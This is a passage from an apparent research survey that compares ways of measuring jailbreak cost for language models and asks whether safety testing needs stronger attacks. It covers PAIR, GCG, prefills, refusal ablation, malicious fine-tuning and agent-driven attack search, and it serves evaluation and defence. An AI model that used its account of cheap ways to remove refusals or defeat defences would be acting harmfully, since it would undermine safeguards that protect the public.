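where cᵢ is the number of calls up to the first success on request i, or the whole budget if the attack fails. Suppose the budget is 100 calls and an attack succeeds on one request at the third call, succeeds on another at the seventh, and fails on a third request. The average is (3 + 7 + 100) / 3, or about 37 calls, and most of that comes from the one failure. A low average can therefore mean that an attack is quick or simply that it seldom fails.

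As in Feng and colleagues' comparison, which attack looks better can depend on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP, an attack in which a second model searches through branching rewrites of the request, succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%.

Counting only target calls leaves out the attacker's own computing. ReNeLLM needed only 3.9 target calls on average across five models, by far the fewest of the attacks that search. But it checks each rewritten prompt before sending it, and may call its own attacker model many times before it queries the target once. PAIR made more target calls but far fewer attacker calls. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) also allowed each attack 30 target calls per request and did not count calls to attacker models, filters or judges. That limit equalises exposure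 to a company's monitoring, but the attacks' computing costs may still differ greatly.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as one query. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each GCG step as one query, although a step evaluates 128 candidate strings. Their ten-query GCG attack would be about 1,300 queries under Chao and colleagues' convention.

Counting tokens corrects for some of this. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), PAIR used about 348,000 tokens with its default settings and 65,000 with a reduced set-up. When the researchers limited PAIR to the number of tokens their own attack had used, PAIR's success rate fell substantially.

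How much an extra query helps the attacker also depends on the attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success grows polynomially with the number of sampled answers when the attacker adds nothing to the prompt, but can grow exponentially when the attacker injects adversarial text.

### FLOPs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a TFLOP is a trillion of them. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes roughly

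2 × N × L

FLOPs, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

Ehghaghi and colleagues use this rule to put different attacks on one scale. Take a model with 7 billion parameters. In a template attack, the model writes one answer, and at 250 tokens this costs

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 250 = 3.5 TFLOPs.

A GCG step runs the model on 128 candidate strings and also calculates a gradient, which the researchers charge as three more passes. The request and the string together come to about 100 tokens, so the search in one step costs

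(128 + 3) × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 ≈ 183 TFLOPs.

Generating an answer to test the new string adds another 3.5. The GCG step therefore takes about 50 times as much computing as the template attempt, though both count as one query. A PAIR attempt takes the same computing as a template attempt, plus a pass through the attacker model. All three attacks also need a judge, which these figures don't include.

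### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. For every budget of λ steps, they calculated two quantities:

- risk, R(λ), the share of requests broken within λ steps
- average compute, C(λ), the FLOPs spent on all requests within λ steps, divided by the number of requests

A risk-compute curve plots an attack's success rate against the compute it uses. A steep rise means the attack succeeds on many requests with little compute, and a flat stretch means that more compute doesn't raise the success rate.

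The researchers reduce each curve to two numbers. The first is compute to 50% risk,

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5.

Suppose each attempt uses 5 TFLOPs and an attacker has 100 requests. The first round of attempts succeeds on 30 requests, and the second round retries the other 70 and succeeds on 25. The 170 attempts use 850 TFLOPs in total, so average compute is 8.5 TFLOPs per request and risk is 55%. Since the first round fell short of 50% risk, compute to 50% risk is 8.5 TFLOPs.

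The reported figure averages compute over all requests, including those the attack failed to break, so it understates the compute needed per success. The attacker used 850 TFLOPs to break 55 requests, or about 15 TFLOPs per success. At exactly 50% risk, the compute per success is twice the reported figure.

The other number is average efficiency, which Ehghaghi and colleagues describe as the risk gained per unit of compute. Their formula is

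AE = (area under the risk-compute curve) / (highest average compute).

As printed, this formula divides an area, which is risk multiplied by compute, by compute, so it gives an average risk between 0 and 1. The study's tables list risk per TFLOP, which would require dividing by compute again. The values are still useful for comparisons within the study. On Qwen2.5-7B, average efficiency was 0.023 per TFLOP for templates, 0.0136 for PAIR and 0.0013 for GCG.

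Average efficiency also distinguishes between attacks that never reach 50%. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither PAIR nor GCG reached 50%, but PAIR was seven times as efficient.

### Size, training and cost

The table shows the compute, in TFLOPs, that each attack needed to reach 50% risk on 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. A dash means the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

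| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | – (31%) | – (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference optimisation | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
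| Tulu 3 8B, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | – (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed ten times as much compute as PAIR and nearly 18 times as much as templates to succeed on half of the requests. It also succeeded on fewer requests overall, so an attacker who only wants answers from that model has no reason to start with GCG.

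Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but hardly better protected against templates. Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Much of this difference would appear even if the larger model were no harder to jailbreak, because a GCG step on a model with 14 times as many parameters takes roughly 14 times as much compute. For templates on the smallest model, generating the target's answers takes very little compute, and most of the total appears to come from the judge, which uses the same amount whatever the target. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion because they don't depend on these amounts of compute. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while that of templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

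The Tulu 3 results avoid this problem because all four versions have the same number of parameters. Its developers trained the base model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning. The compute that templates needed to succeed on half of the requests then fell from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs by the end of reinforcement learning. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have made refusing a lower priority.

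However, the figure of 52.4 is not robust. After supervised fine-tuning, templates succeeded on almost exactly 50% of requests in ten steps, and at a slightly lower rate the table would show a dash instead. The templates' success rate rose from 50% to 90% on the same requests, which is stronger evidence that the later stages made the model easier to jailbreak.

Reinforcement learning for safety had mixed effects. The SafeRL version of Qwen3 4B was moderately harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to training on natural-language attacks, which GCG's strings do not resemble. With PAIR, the ordinary model was harder to break at low budgets and the SafeRL model at higher ones, so a single success rate at ten steps would not show this reversal.

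The cost of attacking the SafeRL model with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment cost the most to elicit and cybercrime the least. For cybercrime, templates were more efficient against the SafeRL model than against the ordinary one. Anyone worried about a particular harm needs the cost for that harm, because the average may be far off.

### How far the FLOP figures can be trusted

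Ten steps is far fewer than GCG's original 500, which *NeuronFuzz* (2026) also used. Each step changes at most one token, so in Ehghaghi and colleagues' version, the model gives its tenth answer after at most nine changes to a 20-token string. At 183 TFLOPs per step, 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 92,000 TFLOPs. The dashes in the table therefore mean only that GCG had not broken half of the requests early in its search, and its success rates are weak evidence of what a full run would achieve.

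The totals also look too low for the judge that the paper describes. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters, and the paper puts its average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. One pass at 2,000 tokens would cost

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs.

But the total for templates is 22.8 TFLOPs on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Both totals are too small to include even one such pass.

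The researchers seem to have counted judging in some form. Ten answers of 320 tokens from the smallest model would take only 3.2 of the 8.2 TFLOPs, and the formula for templates has no other item that could account for the rest. The calculation must have used a shorter judge input than the stated length, about 500 tokens or less. The researchers cut off long requests and answers before judging them, so the stated length may describe the text before cutting.

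This affects the size of the gaps between attacks more than the order of the attacks. With a 32-TFLOP judge pass added, a template attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model would take 35.5 TFLOPs and a GCG step about 219. The ratio between them would be six instead of 50, but GCG would still use the most compute per step. An attacker could also skip the judge and read the answers.

A different problem with PAIR is that its judge can record a success when the original goal has not been met. In one of the paper's examples, the goal was to download pirated files without being caught. After nine rewrites, the prompt had become a request for advice on sharing open-source software. The target model produced an ordinary guide, and the judge recorded a success. The judge was given only the rewritten prompt and the answer, so it could not check them against the original goal. If such cases are common,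 PAIR's reported success rates are too high and its reported costs too low.

Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the study on JailbreakBench and got almost the same ranking of models, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets share some requests and the same judge was used for both, so a systematic judging error would probably appear in both.

Even a correct FLOP count leaves out memory, waiting time and how well a calculation runs in parallel. It also doesn't reflect differences in capability between attacker models of the same size. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets and found that more capable models are better attackers, and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

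A FLOP count also leaves out the work of inventing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as using zero FLOPs. It excludes such attacks, arguing that developers will probably patch them in newer models. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's testers also found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on the new model.

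### Fitting curves to attack effort

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured success against FLOPs, across several model families and sizes. They compared optimisation-based attacks, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from repeated samples, and genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the best prompts found so far. They then fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's results. In its simplest form, such a curve is

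S(C) = Sₘₐₓ × (1 − e^(−C/C₀)),

where S is the success score after compute C, Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. After spending C₀, an attacker has reached about 63% of the ceiling.

The ceiling and C₀ together are more informative than either alone because a fast attack can have a low ceiling, making it better at small compute budgets but worse at large ones. Suppose attack A has a ceiling of 60% and a C₀ of 10 TFLOPs, while attack B has a ceiling of 90% and a C₀ of 100 TFLOPs. At 20 TFLOPs, A has reached 52% and B only 16%. At 200 TFLOPs, A has levelled off at 60% and B has reached 78%.

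Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on rewriting prompts tended to use compute most efficiently, which agrees with the Qwen and Tulu tests, where PAIR and templates used little compute. To investigate why rewriting was more efficient, they started rewriting and optimisation attacks from the same prompt and compared the next change that each made. The rewriting attacks made more progress and produced prompts that were harder to spot.

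Misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other harms. This may depend on a model's training, since misinformation was among the harms on which Qwen3 4B SafeRL improved most.

When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, success also rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, far below 50%. Optimising on a model with a sixteenth of the parameters takes much less computing, but in this test no amount of optimisation within the budget would have made up for the poor transfer.

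### Money

To estimate what jailbreaks cost for its leaderboard of hosted models, FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, then calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that it cost $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 to develop one for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. That is a lower limit set by how far they searched, so the true cost could be $15,000 or a million dollars, and we cannot tell from the results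 which of the two models is harder to break.

A cost in money combines computing, queries and the prices companies charge, and people outside the field understand it. But it changes when those prices change, even if the model doesn't. FAR.AI's figures leave out the cost of building the toolkit, and they assume an attacker who makes little effort to learn from the results. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The researchers also held some attacks back. The figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with one set of tools, and FAR.AI says they are not market prices.

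None of the four models has open weights, so most of the attacker's spending on the strongest one may go toward getting past filters and monitors. An attacker could do far more with the same $14,000 against a downloaded model, because they can run it without those defences.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a rough metric, but unlike FLOPs, it includes the thought needed to find an approach that works. In his December 2025 talk, he compared two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

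The time also depends on the request. On one model, the specialists needed around five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by the companies, such as adding classifiers, rather than to the models' greater intelligence. In a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness.

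Expert time depends heavily on who the experts are and what they already know. The ten-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it excludes the time someone else spent inventing the attack. The specialists also improve with practice. Davies reports that they have developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improved, so two attacks that each take seven hours, a year apart, may not be equally difficult.

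The claim that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems is much less precise. It comes from the written summary of the talk. In the talk itself, Davies gave no hours for open models and said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can alter the weights. The figure is also hard to interpret because the closed models alone differed by a factor of ten. FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro do give times for an open model, between 15 and 150 minutes, but different people ran those tests.

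### Paying once or paying every time

GCG and PAIR normally start again with each request, whereas an attacker who alters a model's weights pays once. If the alteration costs F, an attack costs a per request, and an ordinary answer costs r, then n requests cost

- with altered weights: F + n × r
- with a repeated attack: n × (a + r)

The two are equal when n = F / a, and beyond that number altering the weights is cheaper.

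For small models, editing the model to remove refusals soon becomes cheaper than attacking it anew for each request. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took up to ten GPU hours for 200 requests, or up to ten cents a request at $2 per GPU hour. Their template runs cost a cent or less per request. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. Even at $5, the edit would pay for itself after 50 requests compared with GCG at ten cents each, or 500 compared with templates at one cent each, and editing a smaller model should cost less. If an attacker ran all 500 steps of GCG for each request, the edit would pay for itself almost immediately.

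One example of the one-off cost for a very large model comes from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched in August 2026. Anthropic's study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which gives the study's costs, Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours, worth roughly $4,400, to remove the refusals by editing the weights. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

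The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The $1,200 cost is several hundred times Arditi and colleagues' figure, but small compared with the cost of developing such a model. The difference between 2,200 and 600 hours suggests that Anthropic spent much of the money on trial and error.

An attacker might not even need to pay for an edit to the model's weights. A false cover story got GLM-5.3 to comply in 64% of the tests, and a prefill did so in 92%. The edit raised the rate to 100%. A prefill is the better choice for someone with a few requests. The edit makes more sense for someone who wants the model to work through long tasks without refusing partway, or who wants to share the edited model.

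Sharing altered models lowers the cost of an attack most. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The first person to make one pays F, but F is practically zero for everyone who downloads it afterwards. Running the model still costs money, and GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, but this cost can be modest too. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours and 20 minutes of human attention to turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. At the developer's prices, the computing would have cost $20.40.

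A universal jailbreak for a hosted model is also a one-off expense that many people can share, but the company can block the jailbreak once it discovers it, and the attackers then have to pay for a new one. Nobody can withdraw an altered copy of an open-weight model from the people who already have it.

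## Does safety testing need stronger attacks?

Showing that a defence works requires stronger attacks than most researchers use. Simple attacks are still enough to show that leading open-weight models are vulnerable. Developers deciding whether to release a model's weights usually learn more by measuring what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

### What a failed attack shows

A model is only as safe as the best attack against it allows. If A is the set of attacks that someone could afford to carry out, the model's vulnerability is

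V = the highest ASR(a) over all attacks a in A.

A tester can run only some of these attacks, so the highest success rate in the test is a lower bound on V, leaving aside random error and mistakes by the judge. Testing another attack can raise this bound but not lower it, and V may be close to 100% even if the attacks tested mostly fail. For example, generic prefills mostly failed against gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but one written for that model usually worked.

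The problem grows as developers train models to resist well-known attacks. A bare phrase of agreement may stop working on a model that is no safer against other attacks, and a tester who kept using that phrase would record an improvement in safety.

Researchers may call an attack stronger because it is adaptive (adjusted to the model or defence under test), works reliably across model families, succeeds with less effort, or produces more useful answers. An attack can have one of these strengths without the others. For instance, LLM-Adaptive worked reliably on open models but not on some closed ones, and PAIR can overcome refusals but make the answers much less accurate.

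### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

The best evidence that safety testing needs stronger attacks comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general method such as GCG that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

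Nasr and colleagues' attacks all followed the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. Another used a genetic algorithm, with a language model suggesting the changes, and a third used gradients. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and most defences failed over 90% of the time.

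Most of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for somebody else. Two of them, RPO and circuit breakers, address jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised safety text to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers.

The circuit breaker result matters more for open-weight models because that defence is part of the weights. Single-turn attacks had mostly failed against it in earlier work, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have badly overestimated the defence.

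One experiment also shows how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. The defence, MELON, runs a model twice and compares its actions to detect injected instructions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Most of the success therefore came from persistent search with good feedback, and tailoring the attack to MELON added 19 percentage points.

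The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge probably doesn't explain the high success rates. But they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that takes a week to break may still be worth having if the alternative takes a minute.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find, but because the human figure combines everyone's efforts, it does not show that a single expert would beat the search.

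Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail. This gives no rule for when to stop, but a failed attack is more informative when the tester reports how much effort went into it.

### Using AI agents to improve attacks

Skilled attackers are scarce, so researchers have begun to automate the work of adapting an attack. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of more than 30 existing gradient-based attacks, most of them derived from GCG. An agent wrote a new version of the algorithm, tested it, examined the results and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

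One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the open-weight model that Struppek and colleagues used as a judge. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A second, independent run produced an algorithm that reached 75%. With 40 requests, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the lead over existing methods is probably real, but the difference between the two runs could easily be chance.

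GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a filter, so a success here means it wrongly labelled a harmful message as safe. An attacker would still need to get a harmful answer from the model behind the filter. The attacks also had a large compute budget of up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (300,000 TFLOPs) each, over three times the estimate above for 500 steps of GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters. The older methods had the same budget, so the comparison between algorithms is fair.

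The agents also developed algorithms on three small, older models, using random text as the target. The best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best existing method reached 82% even after automated tuning. Meade and colleagues had found that optimised strings seldom transfer between models, but here it was the algorithm that transferred, and it produced new strings for the new target.

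The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning parts of published attacks. They did much worse when they started with only GCG, even with internet access. The results are good evidence that agents can strengthen a known type of attack, but weak evidence that they can invent a new one.

*Claudini* proposes that this kind of automated search should be the minimum standard for testing defences. That seems reasonable for a defence whose creators claim it resists gradient-based attacks, since a search by agents is easier to repeat than a competition with 500 people. The standard is harder to justify for an ordinary open-weight model, because an attacker can remove its refusals for a few dollars.

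### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Attacks such as PAIR use a second model to write the prompts, and an old attacker model may be too weak to break a new target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* measured this effect across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The researchers first removed the refusals of 22 open models so that they would act as attackers. They then ran up to four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the persuasion-based PAP) on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

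As a measure of general capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores,

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1, so that moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate,

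logit(ASR) = kδ + b,

and found typical values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. According to this formula, it would succeed on about 65% of requests to a target that scored 42%, 31% of requests to an equally capable target, and 7% of requests to one that scored 82%. A tester who used the same attacker model for several years would therefore see success rates fall as the targets became more capable. The lower rates would apply to anyone limited to that attacker, but someone with a newer one might succeed much more often.

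The formula describes a trend with clear exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The choice of attack also shifted the curve, and TAP did best overall when the target was much more capable than the attacker.

General capability is also an imperfect guide to skill at jailbreaking. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. For 90% of the 70 requests, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give a response with the highest harm rating. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its strategy to the target or confused its own role with the target's. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities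 in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Such specialized attackers often work poorly against newer targets, according to the capability-gap study, so a tester may have to retrain them for each generation.

None of this protects a model from someone who edits its weights. PAIR must find prompts that persuade the target model, which becomes harder as the model improves. Refusal ablation and fine-tuning change the weights directly, so a capable model has no obvious advantage against them.

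### When a model reacts to inserted text

Prefilling tests could also be misleading if a model treats its own text differently from text it did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

They used harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers small independent games or blockbusters. With harmful requests, they could not have told whether a model had noticed the inserted text or was refusing its content. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently. They then inserted text that supported the opposite answer, and later asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own.

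Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where in the conversation they were. It never disowned text it had written. It also went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 25% of trials when the researchers inserted reasoning and in 28% when they inserted an earlier reply.

A prefilling attack could fail because the model refuses the request, because it detects that it did not generate the opening, or because the opening conflicts with its usual behaviour. A low success rate does not show which of these was the cause. If the attack failed because of something artificial in the test, a real attacker might not have the same difficulty.

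The tester's own software can affect whether a model disowns inserted text. In one set of transcripts, an evaluation program had added hidden formatting tags to the inserted messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when explaining its judgement, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the text.

The study does not show how often this kind of awareness prevents a jailbreak. The main experiment involved matters of taste, and the models identified the insertions mostly when asked. In a separate experiment where they only had to continue a conversation, they almost never objected to altered text. The results are a good reason to check for the problem in a prefilling test, but they don't justify dismissing every low success rate.

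### Simple attacks still work on many open models

The case for stronger attacks is weakest where existing attacks already succeed. One short, reusable prefill worked on almost every request to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A stronger attack could hardly raise these success rates, although it might take less effort or produce better answers.

Hagendorff and colleagues also used a deliberately simple method, with no training, no search algorithm and no human involvement after the initial instructions. At least one of their attackers drew a response with the most harmful rating from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests and from Qwen3 30B on 71%. When the researchers put the same requests to DeepSeek-V3 directly, only about 4% of its responses received that rating.

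The study's headline success rate of 97.14% counts a request as a success if any of the four attackers got a response with the highest harm rating from any of the nine targets. This allows up to 36 conversations per request, and the figure describes the models as a group rather than any one of them. The rate was 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, another open model, and under 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A tester would learn little from a stronger attack on DeepSeek-V3 but could learn a lot from one on either of the more resistant models.

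### Measuring what the model can do without refusals

A more basic objection to testing refusals is that an attacker with the weights can remove them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise the usual pre-release tests for examining only the version the developer is about to publish. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers used what they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

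The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. They also trained it on specialist material, giving it a web browser for biology and a computer terminal for cybersecurity challenges.

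Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored higher than human experts on those questions. It still did much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that task.

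Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3 and with the open models of the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests but did worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Among the open models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the best in biology, but usually by a small margin. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already available, and these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

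The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others or give them the same tools. A greater concern is that OpenAI was testing its own product and had a stake in the result. The result also dates from August 2025. People can still download gpt-oss, and someone with better training methods may now be able to make it more capable than OpenAI did.

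Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a much cheaper test, which outsiders can run. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = compliance × accuracy,

where compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. The safety gap is

E without safeguards − E with safeguards.

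Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly, so E is 0.03. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, E rises to 0.57 and the safety gap is 0.54. A smaller model with the same compliance rates but 40% accuracy would have a gap of 0.36.

The toolkit removes refusals by ablation or by fine-tuning, which in one experiment used just 51 harmful examples. Dombrowski and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size. The gap adds information that a success rate cannot provide, because if two models both comply with 95% of requests after an attack, the one that knows more is more dangerous.

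The product of the two scores is still a rough proxy. It multiplies averages from different sets of questions, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model complied mainly on questions it would answer badly. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that always complies but guesses every answer would have an E of about 0.25. A high score on such questions also doesn't establish that a model could guide someone through a real attack.

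When the toolkit appeared in July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues still list such tests among the unsolved technical problems for these models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to limit the harmful information a model learns. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier.

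The removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws to 81.0%, below the 85.7% that Constantin reports for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. Without the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash. By this measure, the release did not give attackers a better open model than they already had, even though the model's refusals were easy to overcome.

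Despite the removal, K3.1 Pro probably retains any knowledge that Kimi K3 gained from its original training text, because Kimi's announcement describes it as a version of K3 with much more training added. Someone could also fine-tune the model on the kind of data that Moonshot left out. A malicious fine-tuning test would measure how much of the lost ability this restores, which the scores reported by AsiaOne and Constantin don't show.

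Evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering biology data before training has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous topics, that the effect is fairly durable, and that one method added less than 1% to training compute. They think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering may be hardest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

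OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It had filtered the model's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. The filtering was mild, so its failure is weak evidence about stricter filtering.

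### Do published attacks help attackers?

Stronger attacks are useful to attackers as well as to testers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that keeping their work secret would be more dangerous, because developers would go on relying on defences that only appeared to work. *Claudini* comes with all of its attacks and code. Wallace and colleagues were more cautious, describing their training only in general terms and not releasing the altered model.

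A company can block a published attack on its hosted model, but the attack keeps working on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Publishing an attack on an open-weight model may still add little to what attackers can do, because they can already remove the model's refusals or download a copy with them removed. The risk seems greater for attacks on hosted models and new defences, where attackers lack these easy alternatives.

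Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing success rates and withholding the method, but this makes the results harder to check. Fang and colleagues' reruns suggest that, without the code, other teams often cannot fully reproduce an attack even from a paper that describes it. A compromise is to give the full method only to the developer and other testers, which works best when the finding concerns one model.

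### Matching the test to its purpose

The case for stronger attacks is convincing when the purpose is to test a defence. Anyone who proposes a defence is claiming that attackers will fail, and Nasr and colleagues showed how often such claims are based on tests with weak attacks. If the defence is built into an open model's weights, the test should also include attacks that change the weights. SEAM, for instance, makes harmful fine-tuning backfire but offered little protection against refusal ablation.

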